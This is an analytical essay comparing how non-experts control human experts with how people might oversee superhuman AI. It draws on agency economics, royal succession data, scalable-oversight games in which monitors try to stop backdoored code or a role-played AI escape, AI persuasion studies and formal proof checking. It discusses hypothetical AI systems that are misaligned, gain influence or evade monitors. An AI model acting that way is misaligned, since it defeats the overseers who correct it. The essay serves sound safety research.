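# Where the analogy between constraining human experts and constraining superhuman AI breaks

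## How non-experts control experts, and the claim that the same will work for AI

People who know less about a job regularly control people who know more about it. Patients hire surgeons, shareholders hire chief executives, and legislatures hand rule-making to agencies full of specialists. Economists and lawyers call the difficulty of doing this the principal-agent problem, and over centuries societies have built contracts, audits, licences, courts and professions that limit it. Now that AI systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision, some writers argue that the same arrangements will still work when the expert is a machine more capable than any person. Critics reply that these arrangements depend on facts about human beings that nobody had to write down, because they have been true of every expert so far.

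### A surgeon and a hospital board

A hospital board might consist of an accountant, a lawyer, a retired headteacher and a few others, none of whom could judge the quality of a bowel operation by watching it. The board can still employ a surgeon and usually control her conduct.

A hospital checks a surgeon's work by counting her infections, deaths and repeat operations, and a pathologist examines the tissue she removes. If she does badly, the board can dismiss her, a regulator can take her licence, and a patient can sue. Family doctors consider her reputation when deciding whether to keep sending her patients, and a patient who doubts her can ask a rival for a second opinion. During an operation, the anaesthetist and the nurses can refuse to continue. Her training has also given her professional norms, so she would be ashamed to take some shortcuts even if nobody were watching. The hospital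 allows her to perform only certain operations and gives her no control over its money. It is also liable for her negligence, which gives its managers a reason to maintain the other controls.

These mechanisms do fail, and hospitals have kept dangerous surgeons on for years while nurses complained. But the board needs to know very little about surgery to use them. They depend instead on facts about the surgeon: she minds losing her income, she will have the same name next year, she cannot operate without several other people in the room, and she works on one patient at a time, slowly enough for a colleague to object. If these things were not true, it is unclear what the board's committees and forms would achieve.

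### The terms

A principal is the person or body that delegates a task, and an agent is the person or AI system that carries it out. This is the economists' sense of the words, and the one that fits the argument about AI. The legal sense is narrower. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes it from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, which requires both sides to have agreed that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

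The relation is hard to manage because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as how the surgeon's last ten cases of this kind really went. Hidden action is what the agent does unseen, such as how much care the surgeon takes with the final stitches. More checking never fully removes either one, because the principal chose this agent for her specialised knowledge and so cannot check her completely, a point Kolt takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. An agency rent is what the agent gains from what the principal cannot see.

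Weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can copy them exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and memory, and a company may run thousands of instances from the same weights. A surgeon has no such division, so when people say that "the AI" did something or should answer for something, it helps to ask whether they mean the weights or an instance.

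The principal can also be hard to identify. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that four parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the host that serves it, the developer who built a product around it and the user who types the request. None of them has all the control that the law expects of a principal.

### Hanson's argument from agency economics

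The economist Robin Hanson argued for trusting what we already know about agents in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a catastrophe without a sudden machine uprising. Christiano argued that machine learning is very good at reaching goals people can measure over short periods, but much worse at helping them work out what would actually serve them. In his scenario, as AI takes over more work, companies, police forces and investment advisers drift towards whatever is easy to measure. Police, for example, reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security. AI systems that seek influence do well under these conditions, and eventually so many fail together that people cannot recover control.

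Hanson reads Christiano's argument as a claim about agency rents. Every agent costs something, and one whose work you can't fully observe costs more, either because it collects a rent or because you get less of what you wanted, which he calls agency failure. He finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the work done through agents, which would still leave you better off for using them. Christiano's argument requires the losses to exceed the gains by enough to leave people ruinously worse off than before. Hanson knows of nothing in the academic literature that supports this. Economists have found that agency gets harder when more is hidden, when outcomes are noisier, when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, when the agent is hard to replace, when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes, and when agents can coordinate. Greater intelligence in the agent,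 all else equal, is not among these factors. Economists usually model agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are still modest.

A small textbook-style calculation shows how cleverness drops out. A queen gives a minister a project worth 100 to the crown if it succeeds. If he works hard it succeeds with probability 0.8, and if he coasts, 0.4. Hard work costs him 10. The queen sees only success or failure, and he has no money for her to take back, so she offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. He works hard if

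0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, that is, if *b* ≥ 25.

With a bonus of 25, he expects to receive 20 for effort that costs him 10, and the other 10 is his agency rent. The crown keeps 60 on average. It would keep 70 if the queen could watch him and pay only for his effort, and 40 if she offered no bonus. In general, the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the chance of success if he works hard, *q* is the chance if he coasts, and *c* is the cost of his effort.

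Suppose instead that coasting succeeds 0.6 of the time. The queen can then infer less about the minister's effort from the outcome, so the bonus needed to make him work rises to 50, which would leave the crown only 40. She does better by offering no bonus and letting him coast, which leaves the crown 60. The minister earns no rent, but the crown still gets less than the 70 it could have had, which is agency failure in Hanson's sense.

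The minister's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, because he already calculates perfectly. His rent depends on how much the outcome reveals about his effort and how much he dislikes making it. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He doesn't think it's obvious that the child does worse with abler ministers, or in a country where ministers are generally abler, and he suspects the opposite. He thinks anyone who claims AI is radically different should have to show why. He grants that AIs which earn more than humans could save, invest and end up owning most capital, but this is a different worry from Christiano's. He also thinks it's too early to work on AI agency problems before anyone knows the details of powerful AI. That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, when companies sell AI agents that browse, buy and book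 for customers.

The calculation also shows that the argument leaves out the possibility of the minister taking the 100, or the crown. He has only two options, work or coast, and the queen knows the odds and costs of both. The calculation also assumes that someone makes sure he gets exactly 25. A commenter on the post that answered Hanson's said that this whole class of models combines unlimited reasoning with a very short list of possible actions, so the models can't show what an agent could do with extra intelligence. If so, the literature may not have found smart agents dangerous because it never modelled the question. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later examined this possibility in a survey of agency models.

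Some of what economists know is also closer to Christiano's view than Hanson allows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point AI researchers to a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks, only some of them measurable. A teacher paid by test scores will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a flat salary can work better. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's mechanism, but the harm is worse schools, and the result doesn't imply a loss that grows without limit.

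Hanson's claim also depends heavily on "all else equal", and AI may change several items on his list at once. Instances of one model might coordinate more easily than rival ministers do, and more of what they do may stay hidden.

### What happened to child monarchs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took the example literally. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, also from 2019, he lists young rulers whose agents turned on them. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest, though he was an adult by then. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues more broadly that economists study agents in places where institutions are strong and somebody punishes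 egregious behaviour, but that agents who can get away with it betray their principals as much as possible. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI, which Armstrong thinks we can't count on.

Readers of the post objected that the list suffers from an obvious selection bias. Adult kings lost their thrones too, so the relevant question is whether child kings lost theirs more often. Armstrong replied that he had used the example because Hanson did, and that he wanted to show a kind of betrayal that the economic literature rarely if ever lists. His reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how often child kings lost their thrones.

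Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) collected relevant data in *Delivering Stability*, a study of rules of succession. They recorded how each reign ended for 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They treated a regent as the servant of the child in whose name he ruled, so a regent's coup against that child counts as a deposition.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share whom domestic rivals deposed | Mean age at accession | Mean reign |
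|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture (eldest son inherits) | 451 | 16% | 26.0 | 21.6 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 30.4 | 12.4 years |
| Agnatic seniority (next brother inherits) | 124 | 57% | 35.3 | 9.1 years |

Election and seniority existed largely to produce capable war leaders. Primogeniture gave the throne to whoever was born first, often someone young and sometimes inept, yet those monarchs were by far the least likely to be deposed. When Kokkonen and Sundell compare periods within the same state, the risk of deposition is still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise just because only strong kings managed to introduce primogeniture.

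The results for age at accession support the same conclusion. Under the study's own coding of depositions, each additional year of age raised a monarch's risk of being deposed by about 2%, which compounds to roughly 50% over twenty years. Under an alternative coding, which leaves out most murders and deaths in civil wars, age made no significant difference. So youth did not generally make monarchs more vulnerable. However, the estimate fits a single trend across all ages, so it could miss a higher risk for monarchs under fifteen.

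For actual children, the evidence is a historian's judgement. Emily Joan Ward writes in History Today's *Minor Monarchs* that nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne under the age of 15 between 500 and 1500, and that their reigns did not inevitably bring instability. Their prospects depended heavily on the period. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his two young sons were killed by their uncles to keep them from sharing royal power, and such violence was fairly common in early medieval dynasties. By the eleventh century, youth had become a weak argument for passing over an heir. Inheritance customs left fewer adult relatives with a competing claim, and kings arranged support for their young heirs in advance. In 1212, for example, the king of Scots and his son swore loyalty to John of England's four-year-old heir, who succeeded in 1216 with William Marshal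 as guardian of king and kingdom.

Hanson was right that a wide gap in ability between ruler and minister does not by itself ruin the ruler, and Armstrong was right that weak kings were safe because of the arrangement around them. Kokkonen and Sundell explain that arrangement by the interests of the people near the throne. A known heir assures the nobles that someone will keep rewarding them after the king dies, and a young heir has time to wait for the king's death. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to lose the throne as those whose sons did, though this measure is imperfect because the eventual successor was not always the intended one. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) finds that family members also shielded rulers from challenges by the elite across 27 European monarchies.

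All of this protection depends on ministers and heirs who age, want offices and lands, and know that a failed coup usually ends in their own deaths. It also took centuries to develop. Manuel Eisner's count of royal murders, which Kokkonen and Sundell cite, falls from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Another of Armstrong's readers worried that AI may not leave institutions that much time.

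Counts of depositions also don't measure how much control a ruler kept while on the throne. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. A regent who ran the kingdom for his own profit for ten years and then handed over the crown would count as a success in these data. Christiano worried mostly about losses of this kind, in which people keep formal authority but gradually lose real authority.

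### What institutions add to a contract

Punishment is only part of what surrounding institutions do for a principal. They also fill in what the principal forgot to ask for.

The ideal agreement between a principal and an agent would be a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the finding that such contracts are routinely impossible to write, because people fail to foresee what will happen, extra terms cost money to draft and enforce, and courts cannot observe or verify some things. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons,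 so misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central example is a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. Its designers trained it in an empty room, but in use a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot drives through it. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term to her contract. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, get a bad reputation, be criticized or feel ashamed. They conclude that any robust way of aligning AI will have to draw on norms from outside the reward, as the worker does.

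In 2018, getting a machine to learn the norm looked like the harder half of the problem. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing can now usually identify breaking the vase as a violation. But the worker also had something to lose by ignoring the norm, which training on text doesn't give a model.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI can cause an agency problem even without selfish interests. A human agent arrives with her own wants, whereas a designer supplies an AI's goal, so in principle the designer and the AI share it. But any divergence between the stated reward and what people value recreates the conflict of interest, because the system then does well by its reward at their expense. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its principals intend.

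### The test for each mechanism

Kolt groups the tools for governing agents by whether they mainly apply before, during or after the agent's work. Incentives, such as profit shares, performance pay and the prospect of a fine, are set beforehand. Monitoring takes place during the work, through supervision, reviews and audits. Enforcement comes afterward and includes ending the relationship, legal penalties up to prison, and informal sanctions such as disgrace. He claims that lawyers and economists developed all three for humans, acting alone or through corporations, and that none has a simple analogue for AI agents, which may not respond to pay, may work too fast for people to follow, and may be costly to shut down once a business depends on them.

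The law has long governed corporations, which are artificial agents, but penalties on them work because they reach people. This makes corporations a weaker counterexample than they seem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that Google's concern about giving offence comes from the ethics of its employees and shareholders, and from how consumers, advertisers and investors react.

Kolt cautions that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates its company's policy, whereas incentives address bad motives. That is true of many present failures, but it is less reassuring as the systems improve, since improvement makes them more competent but does not necessarily fix their motives.

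His three groups don't quite cover every mechanism in the hospital. The anaesthetist who puts down her instruments is withholding something the surgeon can't do without, which is different from changing the surgeon's incentives, reporting on her or punishing her. It is therefore more useful to take the mechanisms one at a time and ask what each requires of the agent and whether an AI has it. Dismissal, for instance, requires an agent who loses something by leaving and an employer who can make her leave. Where an AI lacks the necessary property, engineers or legislators may or may not be able to supply it. The answer can also differ between an instance, the weights it runs on and the company that owns them. Even if Hanson is right that intelligence isn't dangerous in itself, a mechanism could still fail because it relied on something that only people have.

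Here, a system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than any human expert. The capability gap is how far the agent's ability exceeds that of whoever must check its work. Neither term implies that the system is better at everything. Chess programs have been much stronger than the best human players for many years, but they do nothing else. Current general-purpose systems outdo specialists on some well-defined problems in mathematics and programming, but still need people to step in during long, loosely specified work.

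The surgeon's ability also far exceeds her board's, but the board can rely on other surgeons to read her notes, repeat her scan and give evidence against her. No person can fill that role at a task where an AI is superhuman, so the only available reviewer may be another AI.

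## Checking the work of someone more capable

A principal who can't find anyone good enough to review an agent's work can still judge the outcome, check a result that is easier to verify than to produce, or have experts argue in front of her. Hospitals, mathematicians and courts have long relied on these methods. Some become less reliable quickly as the gap in ability between agent and checker grows, while a good verification procedure barely does, so how well she can check the work depends heavily on which methods the task allows.

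### What each method needs

A board can judge surgeons by counting deaths after bowel surgery, even if it has no surgical knowledge. But it needs many results, and they must arrive soon, be recognisably good or bad, and depend more on the surgeon than on luck. Suppose competent surgeons lose 2% of their patients after an operation and a dangerous one loses 4%. A board that investigates anyone with five or more deaths in 100 operations will investigate a competent surgeon about 5% of the time, but will catch the dangerous one only about 37% of the time. With 500 operations and a threshold of sixteen deaths, it would catch her about 85% of the time with a similar rate of false alarms, but by then about ten more patients would have died than under a competent surgeon. Counting outcomes is therefore a reasonable way to control harms that are common and individually small, but it is no use when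 a single failure would be catastrophic.

Some results are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check doesn't depend on the ability or honesty of whoever supplied the answer. This method needs a standard of correctness that the checker can apply without the expert's help and that covers everything the principal cares about.

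A jury that knows no pathology can listen to two pathologists who disagree about a cause of death. Each has a reason to look for the weakest step in the other's account, so the jury may only have to judge that step. For this to work, the experts must really oppose each other, a lay person must be able to follow the disputed step, and the truth must be somewhat easier to defend than a falsehood. It works less well if the experts share blind spots, as copies of one AI model might.

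### How far apart people are

People developed these methods to check one another, and human abilities differ within limits. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured that range for one skill, changing a stranger's mind in a text chat. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved it by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. After eight hours of coaching, the debaters reached 9.7. Years of training and selection therefore made people roughly twice as persuasive as workers picked more or less at random, and individuals within a group differed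 very little.

The AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points, while the highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9. The gap between the AI systems and the best person was almost as large as the gap between the best person and an ordinary worker.

Persuasion is only one skill, and in mathematics the best people do things most others never could. But a great mathematician usually has colleagues who can follow her proof once she has written it down. They have the same kind of brain, a similar education and about as many working years. There is no obvious reason for an AI's lead over its checkers to stay small enough for them to follow its work.

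Chess players have a way of turning a gap in ability into a probability. Under the Elo rating system, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where *D* is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players expect 50%. The weaker one expects about 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. If overseeing an AI were like playing chess against it, people could keep some control over a slightly better system and would have almost no hope against a much better one.

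The chess analogy understates the overseer's chances in some ways. Chess players both have the same task, but an overseer's task is different from the AI's and often easier. She may only need to find one flaw, she can use tools, and she can refuse to continue. The formula also describes an opponent who is trying to win, and an AI is only an opponent if it is misaligned. The analogy overstates her chances in other ways. Both chess players see the whole board, know every legal move and can tell when they have lost, and the loser can play again. Someone relying on a more capable AI may have none of these advantages.

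### Actions the principal has not thought of

Not knowing every legal move is an especially large disadvantage. Unawareness means that the principal doesn't know a harmful action is open to the agent at all. This differs from hidden action, as when the queen couldn't see whether her minister was coasting. She knew coasting was possible, so she could set a bonus to discourage it, but she could not have done so for something that had never occurred to her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose owners ask it to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people slowly suffocate.

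In 2020, Carlier and Davidson examined whether the economics of agency gives any evidence about such risks, as Hanson's argument implied it might. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists who model limited reasoning usually limit both sides equally or make the principal more capable, as in studies of firms that exploit their customers' mistakes. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so the modest agent rents they predict are weak evidence about a much more capable agent.

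A few economists have modelled unawareness. In one paper, an employer hires a worker without realising that the worker can improve his short-term results at the expense of the firm's future. He does so, and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson thought this followed almost directly from the assumptions, and they expected a similar model of AI to be just as uninformative. People disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, but the model has to assume the answer. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks a few simple terms in a system's objective would rule out harmful behaviour, but an agency model couldn't show whether he had left any out.

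Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied the enormous rents Hanson attributed to it, and he said it didn't. In his account, AI systems collect rents of a normal size, these add up to influence, and most of the harm comes later, from how the systems use that influence. Economists study how large a rent an agent can extract, but not what the agent might do with it, such as raise a private army.

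Hanson replied in the comments that ordinary working relationships surely involve plenty of unawareness, so economists would have had every reason to add it to their models if models without it had failed to explain a large share of real agency problems. He said anyone who thinks AI is different should either explain why unawareness there differs in type or scale, or write the missing models. He rejected the claim that such models would be too simple to be useful, since supply and demand is simple too. A co-author of the survey conceded that a sharp break from past experience counts against the catastrophic scenario, but thought the break would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

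I think the disagreement comes from how principals learn. A manager knows how people pad their expenses because other managers have caught them doing it, and because she could have thought of it herself.

Someone checking an agent's work can't rely on what others have learned about such agents' tricks when the agent is the first of its kind and can think of things that she can't. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for systems slightly more capable than people than for systems far more capable, because people can discover the tricks of the slightly better systems and tell others about them.

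Unawareness affects the three methods differently. A board counts only the outcomes it has thought to count, and a verifier tests only the properties somebody wrote down. An opposing expert, however, can point out an action the principal had never considered, which is a large part of debate's appeal.

### Weak guards and strong attackers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, corrected one fault in the chess analogy by giving the two sides different jobs. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They used the win rates to give each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, and compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as a rough measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play,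 rise with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy produced this pattern.

The four main games gave quite different results:

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains from greater general ability | Guard's estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find a hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
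| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The monitor, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions that Engels and colleagues tried, stronger debaters did not mislead judges more often, and stronger judges did better. Because the two debaters are equally able and take opposite sides, each cancels much of the other's gain in skill.

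The percentages already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on up to the system people are worried about. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In a game that favours neither side, nesting lowers the chance of success. A single check across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. With two checks across gaps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the time.

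Checking in steps can help a great deal if the game strongly favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the AI to be overseen is 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard. A direct check leaves the Guard 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. With five steps, each AI is only 200 points more capable than the Guard checking it, so each Guard is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time. All five succeed 62% of the time, which still leaves a 38% chance of failure. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that allows core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

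None of these numbers is a forecast for a real superhuman system. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and stronger attackers did better mainly because their backdoors worked more often, not because they were better hidden. The multiplication also assumes that each step fails independently. The games do show that the same gap in general ability can be more or less dangerous depending on the overseer's job, so people designing oversight can try to reduce the danger by changing that job.

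### An audience with only one adviser

Each listener in the persuasion experiments heard only one side, whereas a debate judge hears both, and the listeners fared worse. The AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points on the opinion scale, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

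Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage mostly to the amount of information it gave. The AI wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The listeners were very bad at noticing when those claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and they made listeners feel just as well informed.

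In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. This is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, because an official who approves a request straight after reading the AI's case doesn't need to stay convinced. But the participants were members of the public discussing policies with strangers, and nobody was paying them to find errors. A trained reviewer might be more suspicious, and could also require short answers or ask another system to argue the other side. The experiments show what can happen without these precautions, and most people take advice without them.

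### Reviewers who had already done the research

Some experts have been much harder to impress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

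They confidently rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain change in a model's data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. The author who graded it saw at once that this didn't follow. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

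These graders had spent months on the same questions, far more preparation than most reviewers have. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Expert review is therefore quite unreliable even when reviewers and authors are equally capable.

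The study is limited because it covers only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A bigger problem here is that the graders were better at the task than the agents. They could recognise weak research under a lot of competent engineering, but the study couldn't test whether they could have found a subtle flaw in research beyond their own ability.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it flagged many of the faults the authors later complained about. But it listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, because both papers deserved rejection, the results don't show whether the program can recognise bad research or just rejects everything.

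### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a checker can sometimes verify a proof regardless of how much more capable the prover is. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, with many of the proofs also written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before. The checking program doesn't have to find the proof or understand why it is interesting. It applies the same rules to a student's exercise and to a proof that no living mathematician could have produced, so the result is equally trustworthy in both cases unless the program has a fault that a clever prover could exploit.

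The rest of the release shows what happens without such a check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal version, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects some of the remaining proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mathematicians must check the many results without a formal version by reading the arguments themselves.

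A formal check can also leave a gap between the theorem in the code and the theorem people think they have. Suppose someone proves in Lean that every reactor in a certain class is safe. If a mistake in the definition leaves the class empty, the proof is valid but applies to no reactor. A milder mismatch occurred in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the one in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. Still, it took expert readers to notice the mismatch. Someone has to check the theorem's statement and definitions, but these are usually much shorter than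 a proof, so this is a smaller job than checking the whole argument.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Experts who studied an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI, which also came with Lean proofs, told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used existing ideas without properly citing them. And outsiders can only run the check if they have the proof. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

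### Which tasks resemble a proof

A task resembles a proof if someone can write down what counts as success before the work begins and test for it without trusting the agent. Examples include finding a shorter delivery route and making a program run faster without changing its output.

Most software is harder to check than a proof, even though the two seem similar. In the Backdoor Code game, a successful attack had to pass all the program's original tests and still give a wrong answer on an input the attacker had chosen. Programmers can prove that code meets a full specification, but they have to write the specification, and they leave things out for the same reasons that people who draft contracts do. A new drug is even harder to check. A trial can show that it works without anyone understanding how the AI designed it, but the trial takes years and may miss a harm that appears after twenty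 years.

Advice on whether to go to war, reform a pension system or release a more powerful AI is among the hardest to check. The decision may happen only once, the outcome may take decades, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so people can only judge the argument. These are also the decisions for which a superhuman adviser would be most valuable.

AI may surpass experts first on work that people can check, because developers can train a system repeatedly on anything they can score. This is somewhat reassuring, and it fits the results so far. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten experts at several research tasks with an automatic score, but still failed at the open-ended questions. Persuasion is an exception. In text, AI already persuades people better than experts do, and the listeners in the experiments could hardly tell true claims from false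 ones.

Principals can make some advice easier to check. A minister considering a pension reform can ask an AI for its calculations, a source for each claim and forecasts with dates attached, and her officials can examine all of these. They will find it much harder to tell whether the AI weighed the considerations sensibly, or whether it left out an option that would have suited her better. They won't notice the omission if none of them would have thought of that option.

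## Penalties, rewards and mortality

A principal who can check only part of an agent's work can still make misconduct not worth the risk by punishing whatever she finds. A tax office audits a small share of returns, but an audit can cost a cheat far more than he saved. Penalties therefore reduce how much she needs to check, provided the agent has something to lose and cares about losing it.

### When a penalty deters

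The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis in 1968. If the agent is neutral about risk, he refrains from misconduct when

*pL* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what detection would cost him and *g* is what he gains from the misconduct. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of detection and $50,000 to lose. Stealing costs him $5,000 on average, so the threat deters him only from gains below $5,000. Doubling the penalty deters him as much as doubling the chance of detection. Threats are usually cheaper than checks, so a principal has a reason to check rarely and punish severely.

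Severe fines only work on people who can pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the full amount for which they are liable. If the employee owns only $50,000, *L* stays at $50,000 even if a court orders him to pay $1 million. To deter a theft of $40,000, his employer would have to detect more than 80% of such thefts. If he can hide or spend the proceeds, no fine will deter a theft of more than $50,000, even when detection is certain.

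The same limit makes people careless. Suppose a contractor owns $50,000, and his work has a 1% chance of starting a fire that does $1 million of damage. A $2,000 precaution would remove the risk and prevent $10,000 of damage on average, but it would save him only $500 in expected liability, so he skips it. The precaution would be worth its price to him only if he had more than $200,000 to lose.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes the judgment-proof injurer, who can't pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had used the two terms interchangeably. In Becker's condition, being unable to pay lowers *L* and being hard to catch lowers *p*.

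A wider capability gap makes deterrence harder even if the agent has a lot to lose. The chance of detection falls as the agent's work gets harder to check, and the possible gain rises because a more capable agent can do more with stolen money or computing power. A penalty large enough to deter one generation of AI systems may therefore be too small for the next.

### What people stand to lose

Most professionals don't own nearly enough to pay for the harm they could do, but their savings are only a small part of what they would lose if punished for misconduct. A surgeon might have $50,000 in the bank and twenty more years of work at $300,000 a year. If misconduct ended her career and she found no other work, she would lose about $6 million in earnings. With a 10% chance of being caught, that loss would deter her from misconduct that gained her up to about $600,000. Courts can also imprison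 her, and spending or hiding her money beforehand wouldn't protect her from that.

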